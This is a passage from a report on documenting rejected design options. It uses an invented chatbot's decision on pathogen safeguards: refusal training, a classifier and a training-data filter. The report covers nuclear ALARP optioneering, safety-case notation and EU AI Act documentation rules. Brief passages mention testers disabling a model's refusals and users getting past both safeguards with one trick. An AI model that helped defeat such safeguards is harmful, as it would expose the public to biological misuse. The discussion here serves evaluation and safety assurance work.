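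### Adding fields for machine learning

None of these templates has a field for training data or for when to retrain a model. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *RAD-AI*, propose an AI decision record that adds seven fields to MADR. They illustrate it with an imaginary city transport service that uses machine learning to plan routes:

| Added field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Model alternatives | XGBoost, LSTM, linear regression |
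| Dataset | 18 months of data on 2.1 million trips, with GPS and weather |
| Fairness and bias | Monitor under-served districts; accuracy gap of at most 15% between districts |
| Model lifetime | About 12 months before a full refit |
| Retraining trigger | Average error above 5.5 minutes for three days in a row |
| Explainability | A score for how much each input affected a route, for use in audits |
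| Regulatory | Not high-risk under EU law; some transparency duties apply |

Several of these would help someone who inherits the system. For instance, the retraining trigger is a precise condition that an engineer can monitor. But the record is weak on rejected options. The service chose XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, because a public body has to be able to explain its predictions. The record lists XGBoost's weaker ability to model sequences as a consequence of this choice. A reader can therefore work out that the service rejected the LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, because its predictions are harder to explain.

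The stated reason would count in favour of linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so it is usually easier to explain than XGBoost. It was probably rejected because it was less accurate, but the record contains no accuracy figure for any of the three models, and a successor cannot tell whether anyone trained a linear regression model at all. One more line would have been enough, such as "Linear regression: average error of 8 minutes on the same trips, and our limit is 5.5" (an invented result).

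The layout may be partly to blame. Larsen and Moghaddam label the upper half of their example as standard MADR fields, but it contains only Nygard's five parts (title, status, context, decision and consequences) and omits MADR's sections for the options and their pros and cons. "Model alternatives" therefore looks like a new field for AI, although it is a shorter version of those sections without the reasons.

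In the evaluation of RAD-AI, six experienced practitioners rated how well different frameworks cover the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, giving each of ten categories 0, 1 or 2 points. The standard version of arc42, a widely used template for describing a whole software architecture, averaged 7.3 out of 20, and the version with the RAD-AI additions averaged 18.5. The evaluation did not test decision records like this one.

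That is a large improvement, and the raters agreed fairly well. But they were scoring eight additions to arc42, and the decision record is only one of them. They also scored whether a suitable place for the information exists, so a framework could get full marks even if every team wrote "none" under model alternatives. The decision record mainly serves the training methods category, which rose from 0 to 1 and was the only category in the extended arc42 that still got partial marks. Larsen and Moghaddam also acknowledge some circularity, because the list of gaps they used to design the additions also shaped the evaluation.

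The fields were designed for conventional machine learning, and large language models, including prompts and guardrails, were left to future work. A chatbot team can still use the entries on data and regulation. If the decision concerns a safeguard, the team should also record the model version and the other protections the decision assumes, so that nobody applies the record to a system where these differ.

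### Using a proof of concept as evidence

The strongest reason for rejecting an option often comes from trying it. *Proof of Concept as a First-Class Architectural Decision Instrument* (Antognolli and Petrillo, 2026) defines a proof of concept as a short experiment that tests hypotheses within a limited scope to support a decision. Developers often run these experiments but rarely describe how. Antognolli and Petrillo searched for academic papers on the process, but none of the 172 results described it in detail, so they turned to 20 blog posts, white papers and technical reports by practitioners.

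Antognolli and Petrillo assembled a procedure with three stages. First, the team writes down the hypothesis, the measures of success and the data it will collect. Next, it runs the trial in realistic scenarios. Then it compares the results with the original measures and adopts, rejects or revises the option. The team can throw the trial code away afterwards, but it should keep the scenarios, settings, measurements and conclusions so that somebody could repeat the experiment. Antognolli and Petrillo call a trial that settles a decision but leaves no record an "Undocumented Architectural Experiment".

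Their main case comes from a bank that needed software to manage changes to its databases. Staff tried two tools, Flyway and Liquibase, on eight test scripts. Liquibase kept better audit records and undid changes more reliably, but the developers found Flyway easier because it suited SQL, the database language they already used. When they wrote their changes in plain SQL, Liquibase also lost its advantage at undoing them, because with either tool someone had to write the undo steps by hand. The final recommendation was Flyway.

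A record that said only "Liquibase: rejected after testing" might lead a successor to assume, wrongly, that Liquibase had performed worse. It was rejected partly because the bank wrote its changes in plain SQL. If the bank stopped doing that, the decision would be worth reconsidering.

Antognolli and Petrillo applied their procedure to the bank's existing notes and concluded from their own review that the new documents were clearer about requirements and success measures. Their conclusion is believable, but it does not show that the procedure led to a better decision.

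For the pathogen filter, a proof of concept could compare two small models that are identical except for the filter. Before training them, the team might set a pass mark with two conditions. The filtered model must correctly answer no more than half as many dangerous questions as the unfiltered one once testers have disabled both models' refusals, and it must score no more than two points lower on a medical exam. Setting the pass mark in advance stops the team from choosing one that suits the result. The record would then give the size of the models, the pass mark and both results.

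The team should also record why the trial's results might be misleading. A small model may answer few of the dangerous questions correctly even without a filter, which would leave the filter little to improve. At £6 million a year, the filter would cost more than the £2 million of expected harm that a perfect filter would avoid, so no trial result could justify it. The trial would become worth running if the price fell below £2 million, because the decision would then depend on how well the filter works.

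### The chatbot's record, done well and badly

Here is the whole decision as a record of about 150 words. It loosely follows MADR's order and leaves out some optional parts, such as the section on confirming that the team carried out the decision.

```
ADR 14: Safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen

Status: Accepted, 2 March 2026, by the safety and training leads
Applies to: Chatbot version 3

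Decision: Use refusal training and a classifier.
Estimated risk of serious misuse: 1 in 1,000 a year.

The two rejected options were judged on paper, not tested. The first was refusal training alone, which leaves no other barrier against anyone who gets past the refusals. The second was to use both safeguards and a training-data filter. This would be safer, with an estimated 1 in 2,500 chance of an event each year, but it costs £6 million a year and avoids £1.2 million of expected harm, based on £2 billion of harm per event.

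Consequences: If users defeat both safeguards, the model may give
dangerous answers that a filter would have prevented.

Confidence: Low. Both probabilities are expert estimates.

The developer should reopen this decision if the filter costs less than £1.2 million a year or the risk under this design exceeds 1 in 200. It should check both figures before the next training run.

Evidence: Tester report 7, risk estimate v3, filter costing v2, IBIS map.
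```

The entry for the filter opens with a concession that the filter is safer. A critic can see the £2 billion figure and the choice to weigh lives against money, and may object to either. The line on confidence matters because £1.2 million looks more exact than it is. Zimmermann uses the term "pseudo-accuracy" for records that add up weighted scores for things like independence from a supplier, which nobody can measure in whole numbers. Pounds and probabilities at least have a meaning that a reader can check, but a figure produced by multiplying two guesses is no more reliable than the guesses.

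A worse record of the same decision might look like this:

```
ADR 14: Safety approach

Status: Accepted

Decision: We chose industry-leading refusal training and a powerful
classifier, which together give users robust protection.

Alternatives considered:
- Removing all biology from the training data. Rejected because the
  chatbot could no longer answer medical questions.

Consequences: Users are safer.
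```

The alternative here is a straw option, which Zimmermann calls a "Dummy Alternative". His example is a team that justifies its choice of database on the grounds that writing its own would take too long. The straw option above is harder to spot because it resembles the real proposal. The team had discussed a filter for dangerous texts and rejected it because of its cost, but nobody had suggested removing all biology. An auditor skimming the record would conclude that the developer had considered filtering the data and had a sensible reason to reject it. The record also omits the remaining risk and any disadvantage of the adopted design, and it gives a successor no reason to reconsider the filter if it became cheaper.

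A writer who remembers a rival proposal in its least attractive form can produce a straw option without meaning to deceive anyone. The easiest precaution is to ask whoever argued hardest for the filter to write, or at least approve, its entry. According to Capital One's template, people are also more likely to support a decision if the record states their view.

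## Showing in a safety case why a safer option was turned down

The invented chatbot team concedes in its decision record, ADR 14, that the data filter would be safer than the design it adopted. Colleagues may accept that entry, but an outside reviewer would expect the developer to defend the choice. British nuclear operators have long experience of writing such defences. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), they started producing safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Their regulator now expects those cases to cover what else the operator could have done.

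### The duty to reduce risk

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to reduce risks to their staff and to everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". This is commonly called the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) duty, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces it at nuclear sites. ONR's October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, sums up the duty in two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so?

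An operator may turn down a risk-reducing measure only if the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. Showing that a measure costs somewhat more than it is worth is not enough, so ADR 14's comparison of £6 million with £1.2 million does not by itself justify turning the measure down.

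ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) says the operator should document all the options it considered for reducing the risk and give evidence for the criteria it used. It should discard an option only because it is less effective than the chosen one or grossly disproportionate. The chatbot developer can dismiss the option of refusal training alone in one sentence, since it is less effective. The filter is more effective than the adopted design, so the developer has to show gross disproportion or adopt the filter. Extra work for the training team would count only as part of the sacrifice weighed against the reduction in risk.

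The developer may postpone the filter under certain conditions. ONR accepts that an operator may install a quick, simple measure first and a more complete one later. But the developer would then still be planning to adopt the filter, and would need to commit to a date.

Operators can often skip the detailed analysis if they follow what ONR calls relevant good practice, meaning controls that normally satisfy the duty in similar circumstances. ONR does not normally ask for best practice. But in novel situations, good practice is usually only a starting point, and the operator has to compare options in more depth.

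### Optioneering in nine steps

The nuclear industry calls this comparison optioneering. ONR considers it particularly important for novel or complex risks, during the design of major projects, and where no relevant good practice applies. Its guide sets out an indicative process of nine steps, which the chatbot developer could follow like this:

| ONR's step | What the chatbot developer would do |
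|---|---|
| 1. Define the problem | Ask how to stop the chatbot helping someone make a pathogen |
| 2. Identify stakeholders | List biosecurity specialists, training engineers, product managers and finance staff |
| 3. Establish a study team | Choose people from these groups, including someone who favours the filter |
| 4. Identify requirements and constraints | Check legal duties, the release date and access to the training data |
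| 5. Identify options | List refusal training, the classifier, the filter, and partial versions and combinations of them |
| 6. Select factors | Choose misuse risk, yearly cost, medical answers and time needed |
| 7. Evaluate the options | Compare them using estimates and any trials |
| 8. Produce study reports | Write up the filter costing and the risk estimate |
| 9. Record the decision and rationale | Write ADR 14 |

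The developer is most likely to fall short on the fifth step. ADR 14 covers only one filter, at £6 million a year, whereas ONR expects operators to consider partial options too. Suppose a smaller filter that covers only scientific papers would cost £500,000 a year and remove 30% of the risk. It would avoid £600,000 of expected harm, so it would be worth buying even on a plain comparison of cost and benefit. The developer could be right to reject the full filter and still be in breach of the duty because it never considered the smaller one.

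ONR also tells inspectors to look for optioneering that begins with the safest option. The chatbot team began with refusal training and a classifier and asked whether to add a filter. If it had begun with all three safeguards, it would have had to justify removing the filter. The costs and probabilities would be the same, but doubt about the 1 in 2,500 estimate would be a weaker objection to the filter, since a lack of testing is a poor reason to drop a safeguard.

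The type of safeguard also matters, because ONR prefers operators to eliminate a hazard if they can, then to reduce it, and only then to control it. Its example of reducing a hazard is keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site. A data filter similarly reduces the amount of dangerous knowledge in the model, while a classifier leaves the knowledge there and controls who can access it. The analogy is imperfect, because a capable model may work out some of what the filter removed. Still, an inspector who followed this order of preference would lean towards the filter before considering the price.

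One weakness of the process is that the team selects its factors after identifying the options, so it could choose factors on which its favourite does well. ONR's request for evidence to justify the criteria partly guards against this. A team could also guard against it by doing step 6 before step 5.

### What nuclear practice implies for frontier AI

ONR expects options to be compared more rigorously (optioneering) where relevant good practice is lacking. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, has little settled practice. Buhl and colleagues think experts probably have little confidence about which precise actions would reliably reduce its risks to an acceptable level. By ONR's reasoning, a frontier developer should document its rejected options more thoroughly than an operator with an established design, and could not excuse itself by saying the field is too new for anyone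 to know what works.

The developer also could not rely on what its competitors do. ONR ranks sources of good practice by how much weight they would probably carry in court. Officially approved codes of practice come first, followed by regulators' guidance and then other written standards. Unwritten industry practice comes last, and it has to be well established. The chatbot industry is young, so arguing that no other developer filters its data would be a weak defence.

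One objection to applying these expectations to AI is legal. The 1974 Act covers all employers in Great Britain, so it appears to cover British AI developers. But the duty extends only to risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within the employer's control or influence, and ONR's guide does not address whether a stranger's misuse of a chatbot would qualify. Developers elsewhere are under different laws. Developers can therefore learn from the nuclear guidance, but they should not treat it as a rule that already binds them.

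The other objection is that a reactor takes years to design, while AI developers may release several models in a year and could not repeat a full study for each one. ONR's policy on replication offers a partial answer. An operator that builds the same reactor again can generally use the previous plant as a template without reopening old ALARP arguments, provided that the overall risks are low and it takes account of what it has learned since. A chatbot developer could likewise reuse its study of the filter for a minor update. But it would need to redo the study at each large jump in capability, because the estimate of 1 in 1,000 depends on what the model can do. This is manageable if the developer reserves full optioneering for a handful of decisions about catastrophic harm.

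### Is £6 million grossly disproportionate?

The comparison in ADR 14 works out like this, with 0.0006 as the reduction in yearly risk:

```
Expected harm avoided = 0.0006 × £2 billion = £1.2 million a year
Cost ÷ benefit        = £6 million ÷ £1.2 million = 5
```

The ratio of 5 depends on both figures being yearly. If the £6 million were a single payment for a filter that lasted five years, the cost would be £1.2 million a year and the filter would break even.

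British law does not specify what ratio of cost to benefit is grossly disproportionate. The figures in ONR's guide come from John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, who suggested them at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for higher risks to the public. An operator multiplies a measure's benefit by the factor and may reject the measure if it costs more than the result.

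| Factor | Most the developer would have to pay each year | Verdict on the £6 million filter | Yearly risk above which the filter would be required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain comparison) | £1.2 million | Reject | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | £2.4 million | Reject | 1 in 400 |
| 10 | £12 million | Adopt | 1 in 2,000 |

The last column refers to the risk under the adopted design and assumes that the filter always removes 60% of that risk. ADR 14 uses the plain comparison, so both of its reopening conditions would trigger too late for a developer under the ALARP duty. Even at a factor of 2, the developer should reconsider the filter once the price falls below £2.4 million, not £1.2 million.

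The factor also determines whether the filter is worth testing. At a factor of 2, even removing the whole risk would justify spending only £4 million, so no trial could change the decision. At a factor of 10, the £6 million is justified if the filter removes at least 30% of the risk. The current estimate is 60%, and a trial on small models could help show whether the true figure is at least 30%.

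So the decision depends on whether the chatbot poses a low risk or a higher one, and that depends on whose risk the developer considers. Suppose the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 1,000 people in a country of 70 million. Each resident's chance of dying this way would be about 1 in 70 million a year, which is very low, but the risk to the country as a whole is much more serious. ONR's scheme for judging whether a risk is tolerable covers both individual and societal concerns, so the developer would struggle to defend a factor of 2 by citing only the risk to individuals.

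ONR allows this kind of calculation to support an ALARP argument but not to be the whole argument, and most ALARP arguments don't need one. By that standard ADR 14 is incomplete, because its only reason for rejecting the filter is such a calculation. A fuller argument would discuss how the safeguards might fail. ONR expects operators to provide several layers of protection that are as independent of one another as practicable. If the same trick could get a user past both the refusals and the classifier, they would provide less protection than two independent safeguards, and a filter that still worked against that trick would be more valuable.

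Whether the developer can afford the filter does not count either. ONR holds every operator to the same standard regardless of its size or resources, so a start-up could not reject the filter because it was short of money. Lost profit counts as a cost only if the measure causes it. If the developer planned to train a new model anyway, it could count the expense added by the filter but not the cost of the whole training run.

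National interest also does not belong in the ALARP argument. ONR advises operators to state factors such as government policy separately. Under this approach, an AI developer that skipped a safeguard to help its country stay ahead of rivals could state that reason, but could not count it against the safeguard in its ALARP argument.

Finally, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. If 1 in 1,000 a year is too high for an event of this kind, the cost of the filter is irrelevant. The developer would have to reduce the risk some other way or keep the chatbot off the market.

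### Where the rejection fits in the argument

ONR does not prescribe a format for safety cases. Many industries draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. Like IBIS and other notations for design debates, GSN breaks an argument into labelled pieces and links them, but its purpose is to support a conclusion rather than to map an open discussion.

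In GSN, a claim is called a "goal". A "strategy" explains how the writer divides a goal into smaller ones, and the writer keeps dividing until each goal rests on a "solution", which is a piece of evidence. "Context" gives the setting in which a claim holds, an "assumption" is something the writer takes as true, and a "justification" explains why a step is reasonable. A writer can also mark a goal as undeveloped if it still needs support.

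The chatbot's ALARP argument might look like this:

```
GOAL 1: The risk of the chatbot helping someone make a pathogen is ALARP.
  CONTEXT: Chatbot version 3, open to the public.
  STRATEGY: Argue over the safeguards in place and those the
            developer rejected.
```

    GOAL 2: The safeguards in place keep the risk to 1 in 1,000 a year.
      SOLUTION: Tester report 7. Risk estimate v3.

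    GOAL 3: No further safeguard is reasonably practicable.
      CONTEXT: The options in ADR 14.

        GOAL 4: The team considered every safeguard that an informed
                critic would propose.
          [undeveloped]

        GOAL 5: The filter's cost is grossly disproportionate to the
                risk it would remove.
          ASSUMPTION: One event would cause £2 billion of harm.
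          JUSTIFICATION: Why a factor of 2 suits this risk.
          SOLUTION: Filter costing v2. Risk estimate v3.
```

Giving the filter its own goal requires the developer to make a claim that could be false and produce evidence for it. Attaching a justification to the strategy, such as "A data filter would cost too much," would be shorter but a poor choice. The notation puts evidence under goals, not justifications, so a reviewer would have nothing to examine. Citing ADR 14 as context is useful but insufficient, because it shows the reader where to find the options without making a claim about them.

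Refusal training alone does not appear in the outline, because only the options that might have been safer need goals of their own.

Goal 4 is the hardest to support. A developer can list every option it considered and still have missed a better one, as with the smaller filter. Evidence might include a search of published safeguards or a list of proposals from outside experts. Until the developer has such evidence, it should leave the goal marked as undeveloped.

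GSN has a diamond symbol for choice, which writers use in templates to show that different arguments could support the same claim. Habli and colleagues, for instance, use it to let a developer argue about either a general-purpose model or a single-purpose one. The symbol could mislead someone looking for rejected designs, because it doesn't represent alternative systems the developer might have built.

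### A log for the smaller choices

ADR 14 covers one large decision, but a machine-learning team also makes hundreds of small ones, some of which affect safety. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS, a method for collecting evidence about such decisions as the team works. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to installing it in the finished system. In the fourth stage, the team trains the model and keeps a model development log of each decision point and the reasons for the decision.

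Their example is software that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. When a stop sign is within 80 metres on the car's planned path, the detector must find it in 95% of video frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The log is the evidence for three claims in the safety case:

| Claim | What the stop-sign team logs |
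|---|---|
| The type of model is appropriate | It chose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because others had used it successfully in self-driving cars. It also notes YOLO's known problems. |
| The model's parameters are appropriate | It started from a network trained for a self-driving truck, on the grounds that the road scenes were similar enough. |
| The development process is appropriate | It used particular training techniques, such as image mix-up, and recorded how much they improved performance. |

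In each claim, "appropriate" means appropriate for meeting the safety requirements. A team can support all three claims without naming an alternative, and the YOLO example mentions no other detector. An auditor could learn from the log why YOLO was a sensible choice, but not whether a safer detector was available.

Rejected options are easier to see when the team picks the final model. Training is partly random, so it produces many candidates, and several may meet the requirements. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing how often each candidate misses a sign and how often it reports a false one, then selecting a model that no other candidate beats on both counts. The team records the justification in the log.

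Suppose three hypothetical models pass. Model A misses signs in 2% of frames and reports false ones in 0.9%. Model B misses signs in 4% and reports false ones in 0.3%. Model C misses signs in 4.5% and reports false ones in 0.8%. The team can reject C because B makes fewer errors of both kinds. The choice between A and B depends on whether a missed sign or a needless stop is more dangerous in a single frame, and the log should explain how the team decided.

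AMLAS is less demanding than the ALARP duty in one respect. Paterson and colleagues accept that teams choose models for reasons such as performance and ease of reuse, as long as the model meets the safety requirements. A team could therefore reject the safest candidate because it was harder to reuse. Under ALARP, the team would have to show that this difficulty was grossly disproportionate to the extra safety.

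The method is mainly for conventional machine learning, not large language models. For the chatbot developer, it suits the classifier better than the chatbot, because the classifier, like the stop-sign detector, learns from labelled examples. The log could hold the 150 tuning runs that did not need a decision record, and the record could cover the three ideas the team abandoned or postponed.

### What the frontier proposals ask for

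In most proposals for frontier AI safety cases, the developer argues that the risk is below some threshold. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step framework. The developer defines the system and the deployment decision, specifies the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part, and assesses the risk from the parts together. The developer does not compare the system with another design in any of these steps.

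Their example of an acceptable limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe while the system is in use. The invented chatbot's risk over one year is exactly at that limit, and the filter would reduce it to 0.04%. If the developer's estimate for the adopted design were 0.09%, the case would succeed without mentioning the filter.

Buhl and colleagues use a far stricter limit in their sketch, a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a pathogen attack could kill that many people, the chatbot's risk would be 10,000 times too high without the filter and 4,000 times too high with it. Both limits are only illustrations, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on a threshold alone. While nobody agrees on where the limit should be, reviewers can at least ask whether the developer had a safer option and why it didn't take it.

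Buhl and colleagues allow for that question. They describe how other industries divide risks into unacceptable ones, acceptable ones and a middle region in which the operator must make every reasonable reduction. A developer whose risk fell in the middle region would have to discuss the filter. They also advise developers to sketch the safety case during development and use it to identify safeguards to build into the model, such as data filtering. A team that did so would consider the filter before training, when adding it is easiest. Buhl and colleagues recommend keeping records of evidence from this period, but they don't explicitly ask developers to record the options they rejected.

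Habli and colleagues set the safety argument within a wider ethical one. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) includes a claim that the developer has justified its trade-offs between benefits, risks and people's autonomy. They also call for openness about why the developer selected its training data. An argument about the filter could fit under either heading.

One of their examples comes close to a documented rejection, because a reader can see what the rejected model did and why the team replaced it. A research team trained a model to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can be dangerous. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The team then penalised large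 changes during training and altered the information the model received, which reduced the figure to 8%.

However, that model was the less safe option. The second ALARP question is why the team stopped at 8%. A heavier penalty might have brought the model closer to the clinicians' 3%, though perhaps with worse treatment for patients who needed a rapid change. Habli and colleagues do not say whether the team tried one. A hospital would most need this comparison between the chosen model and a more heavily penalised one, which is similar to the comparison between the chatbot and its filter.

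Feakins and colleagues, who draw most directly on the older industries, point out that developers of safety-critical systems must document everything they did about the risks that remain, and that a named risk owner must decide whether to accept those risks. Strictly, the documentation requirement doesn't cover actions the developer declined to take.

Feakins and colleagues give a worked example of a model that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They write that this ability comes from the model's training data and that the developer cannot completely design it out, because there is too much data. They then turn to training the model to behave well and to further guardrails. But their argument applies only to a filter that removes every dangerous text. ONR would ask about a partial filter, and they themselves cite research on filtering training data. The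 example is brief and meant only as an illustration, but it dismisses a safer option in one sentence, which an optioneering study should prevent.

They also suggest that ALARP helps with risks to humanity's survival, where the harm seems infinite and even a tiny probability appears unacceptable. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk, and the developer would have to adopt every conceivable safeguard. ALARP becomes usable only if the developer puts a finite value on the harm or argues without numbers.

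### The problem of confirmation bias

A deeper objection is that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that they are right. A team whose job is to show that a chatbot is safe will pay more attention to the tests the chatbot passed. Clymer and colleagues credit the safety engineer Nancy Leveson with the point that safety arguments often omit important considerations or threats, and that evaluators may not notice. Buhl and colleagues cite Leveson and the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft when they warn that confirmation bias can seriously affect safety cases unless a capable body reviews them.

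Recording rejected options should help somewhat. To write the filter's entry, the team has to name a safer design and estimate how much safer it would be. A reviewer who sees 1 in 1,000 beside 1 in 2,500 knows the developer could have done better and can ask about the difference.

But the team also wants its reasons for rejecting the filter to be right, and biased estimates can easily produce that result. At a factor of 10, the developer has to adopt the filter if it removes 60% of the risk. If the team persuaded itself that the true figure was 25%, the filter would avoid only £500,000 a year, the developer would have to pay at most £5 million, and the team could reject the filter. Without a trial, nobody could prove the lower figure wrong. In its guide, ONR asks for sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating with different estimates to see whether the verdict changes. This offers some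 protection, because the reviewer would see that the rejection depends on an untested number.

Recorded options are even less useful for finding threats that nobody thought of. Refusal training, the classifier and the filter are all ways to stop someone making a pathogen. If the team had never considered that the chatbot might help someone attack a power grid, even a complete list of options for the pathogen problem would not reveal the omission.

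Stating doubts explicitly is more useful against that part of the objection. ONR wants operators to identify potential weaknesses clearly, for instance in the summary of the safety case, where senior managers will read them. In GSN, a marker called an assurance claim point links part of an argument to a separate discussion of how far to trust it. Habli and colleagues attach one to the list of hazardous scenarios, so the developer has to explain how it generated, reviewed and updated the list. This at least lets people dispute whether the list is complete. However, the developer still chooses which doubts to mention, and people are bad at identifying what they have overlooked.

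It would be better for somebody else to raise the doubts. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that evaluators read it alongside the safety case, as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. But they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This makes the ministry's decision weaker evidence against using both.

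Rejected options would give the participants in such a trial something specific to argue about. An outside expert could make the best case for the filter, propose cheaper versions that the developer had missed, and challenge the estimate of its benefit. The developer would have to respond to these arguments. An auditor would still have to check whether the developer's records are truthful.

According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. If Greenblatt is right, asking developers to conclude that their risks are ALARP contributes to those effects. The comparison with the filter would still be useful, because it is informative without a verdict. A developer could report both probabilities, the cost and its confidence in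 each number, and let readers decide whether it should have paid for the filter.

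## Reporting rejected options in model documentation and to regulators

A developer willing to report the filter's cost and both probabilities still needs a document to report them in, because ADR 14 stays in the developer's own repository. Outsiders mostly see model documentation: technical files for regulators, entries in public registers, model cards and system cards. In the European Union (EU), developers must explain their main design choices to regulators who ask, but they can do so without naming any option they rejected. The British government's register of algorithms has a field for alternatives but covers only the public sector.

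### What the EU's AI Act requires

Two annexes to the AI Act list what developers must put in their technical documentation. *Annex IV* (European Commission) applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and are often used to build chatbots. Both annexes include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made".

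Neither list mentions alternatives. A regulator could argue that explaining a choice requires naming the other options, and common definitions of design rationale would support that reading. But a developer could also give a rationale for a key design choice without mentioning the filter as an alternative. For example, it could write that it trained its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests because refusals are cheap and work well.

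Another phrase in Annex IV comes closer to requiring developers to report rejected options. They must describe "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy and human oversight. Suppose a firm that ranks job applicants picks a simple model that recruiters can follow over a complex one that is more accurate. It has to report its decision to trade some accuracy for easier oversight. The obvious way is to describe the complex model and how accurate it was. However, the firm might try to satisfy the requirement with a sentence about balancing accuracy and clarity, since the wording refers only to the solutions adopted.

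Annex IV also requires developers to describe their risk management under Article 9, which obliges them to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Developers would find it hard to show they had done so without discussing safer designs, much as they would under the ALARP duty.

Neither provision helps with the pathogen filter. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, and the filter is a decision about training the underlying model, so Annex XI applies. Annex XI doesn't mention trade-offs. It requires the developer to describe how it cleaned and filtered its training data, but not the filtering options it rejected.

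The two lists also take effect at different times. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation often called the AI Omnibus. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, confirms that the postponement did not affect the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

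| What the rule covers | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released from August 2025 (Annex XI) | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 (Annex XI) | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex IV) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex IV) | 2 August 2028 |
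| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities (Annex IV) | 2 August 2030 |

The date for older general-purpose models comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A high-risk system that is already on the market when its rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. A company that launches recruitment software in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may never have to write an Annex IV file. If the software is intended for public authorities, the company has until August 2030 to comply, and by then it may have to reconstruct the reasons for choices its engineers made four years earlier. Keeping decision records from the start would make the file much easier to write.

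The European Commission can now enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can demand information, request access to a model, require safeguards, request that a developer withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with technical discussions. An official could use these discussions to ask which safeguards the developer rejected, without waiting for the wording of Annex XI to change.

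### Fitting the reasons into 200 words

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code comes with a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which turns Annex XI into short entries. Four of them bear on the filter:

| Entry | Recommended length | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Design specifications of the model, with the rationale and assumptions | 100 words | Regulators, on request |
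| Design specifications of the training process | 400 words | Regulators, on request |
| Decision rationale: how and why the developer made its key choices in training | 200 words | Regulators, on request |
| Data curation, such as cleaning and filtering | 300 words | Regulators, on request, and downstream developers |

None of these entries requires the developer to list alternatives. The form's sample answer for the training process names the training algorithm, Adam, and two training stages. It explains the purpose of the second stage but mentions no other algorithm or sequence of stages that the developer might have used.

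The chatbot's developer could fill in "Decision rationale" as follows. The new details about the model's size, data and training stages are invented, like the rest of the example.

```
We chose a transformer of 70 billion parameters because it was the
largest that met our target for response time. We trained it on web
pages, books and scientific papers, because small models trained
without the papers gave worse medical answers. We trained in two
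stages, general text first and conversations second, so that we could
correct the model's behaviour without repeating the first stage.
```

We trained the model to refuse requests for help making a pathogen, because refusing has little downside and does not affect its answers to ordinary medical questions. A separate classifier screens messages and answers.

We considered removing texts on dangerous biology from the training
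data and decided against it. This filter would be safer: we estimate
that it would cut the yearly risk of serious misuse from 1 in 1,000 to
1 in 2,500. However, it would cost £6 million a year and avoid only
£1.2 million of expected harm, assuming £2 billion per event. Both
probabilities are expert estimates, and nobody has trained a filtered
model. We will reconsider if the filter's price falls below £1.2
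million a year or the risk exceeds 1 in 200.
```

The entry has 195 words, and 93 of them are about the filter. That is enough room for the main reason for rejecting it, the probabilities, the doubt about them, and the conditions for reopening the decision. The developer had to leave out the option of refusal training alone, the names of the people who approved the decision, and the links to the evidence. It also had no room to describe a second contested decision at the same length. The recommended length is therefore tight, but it doesn't justify omitting the filter.

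A developer could omit the rejected option by deleting the last paragraph. The remaining 102 words would still explain how and why the developer made several key choices, so an official reading them would not notice that anything was missing. Adding a prompt to the form, such as "Name the safest option you rejected and explain why", would make the option much harder to omit.

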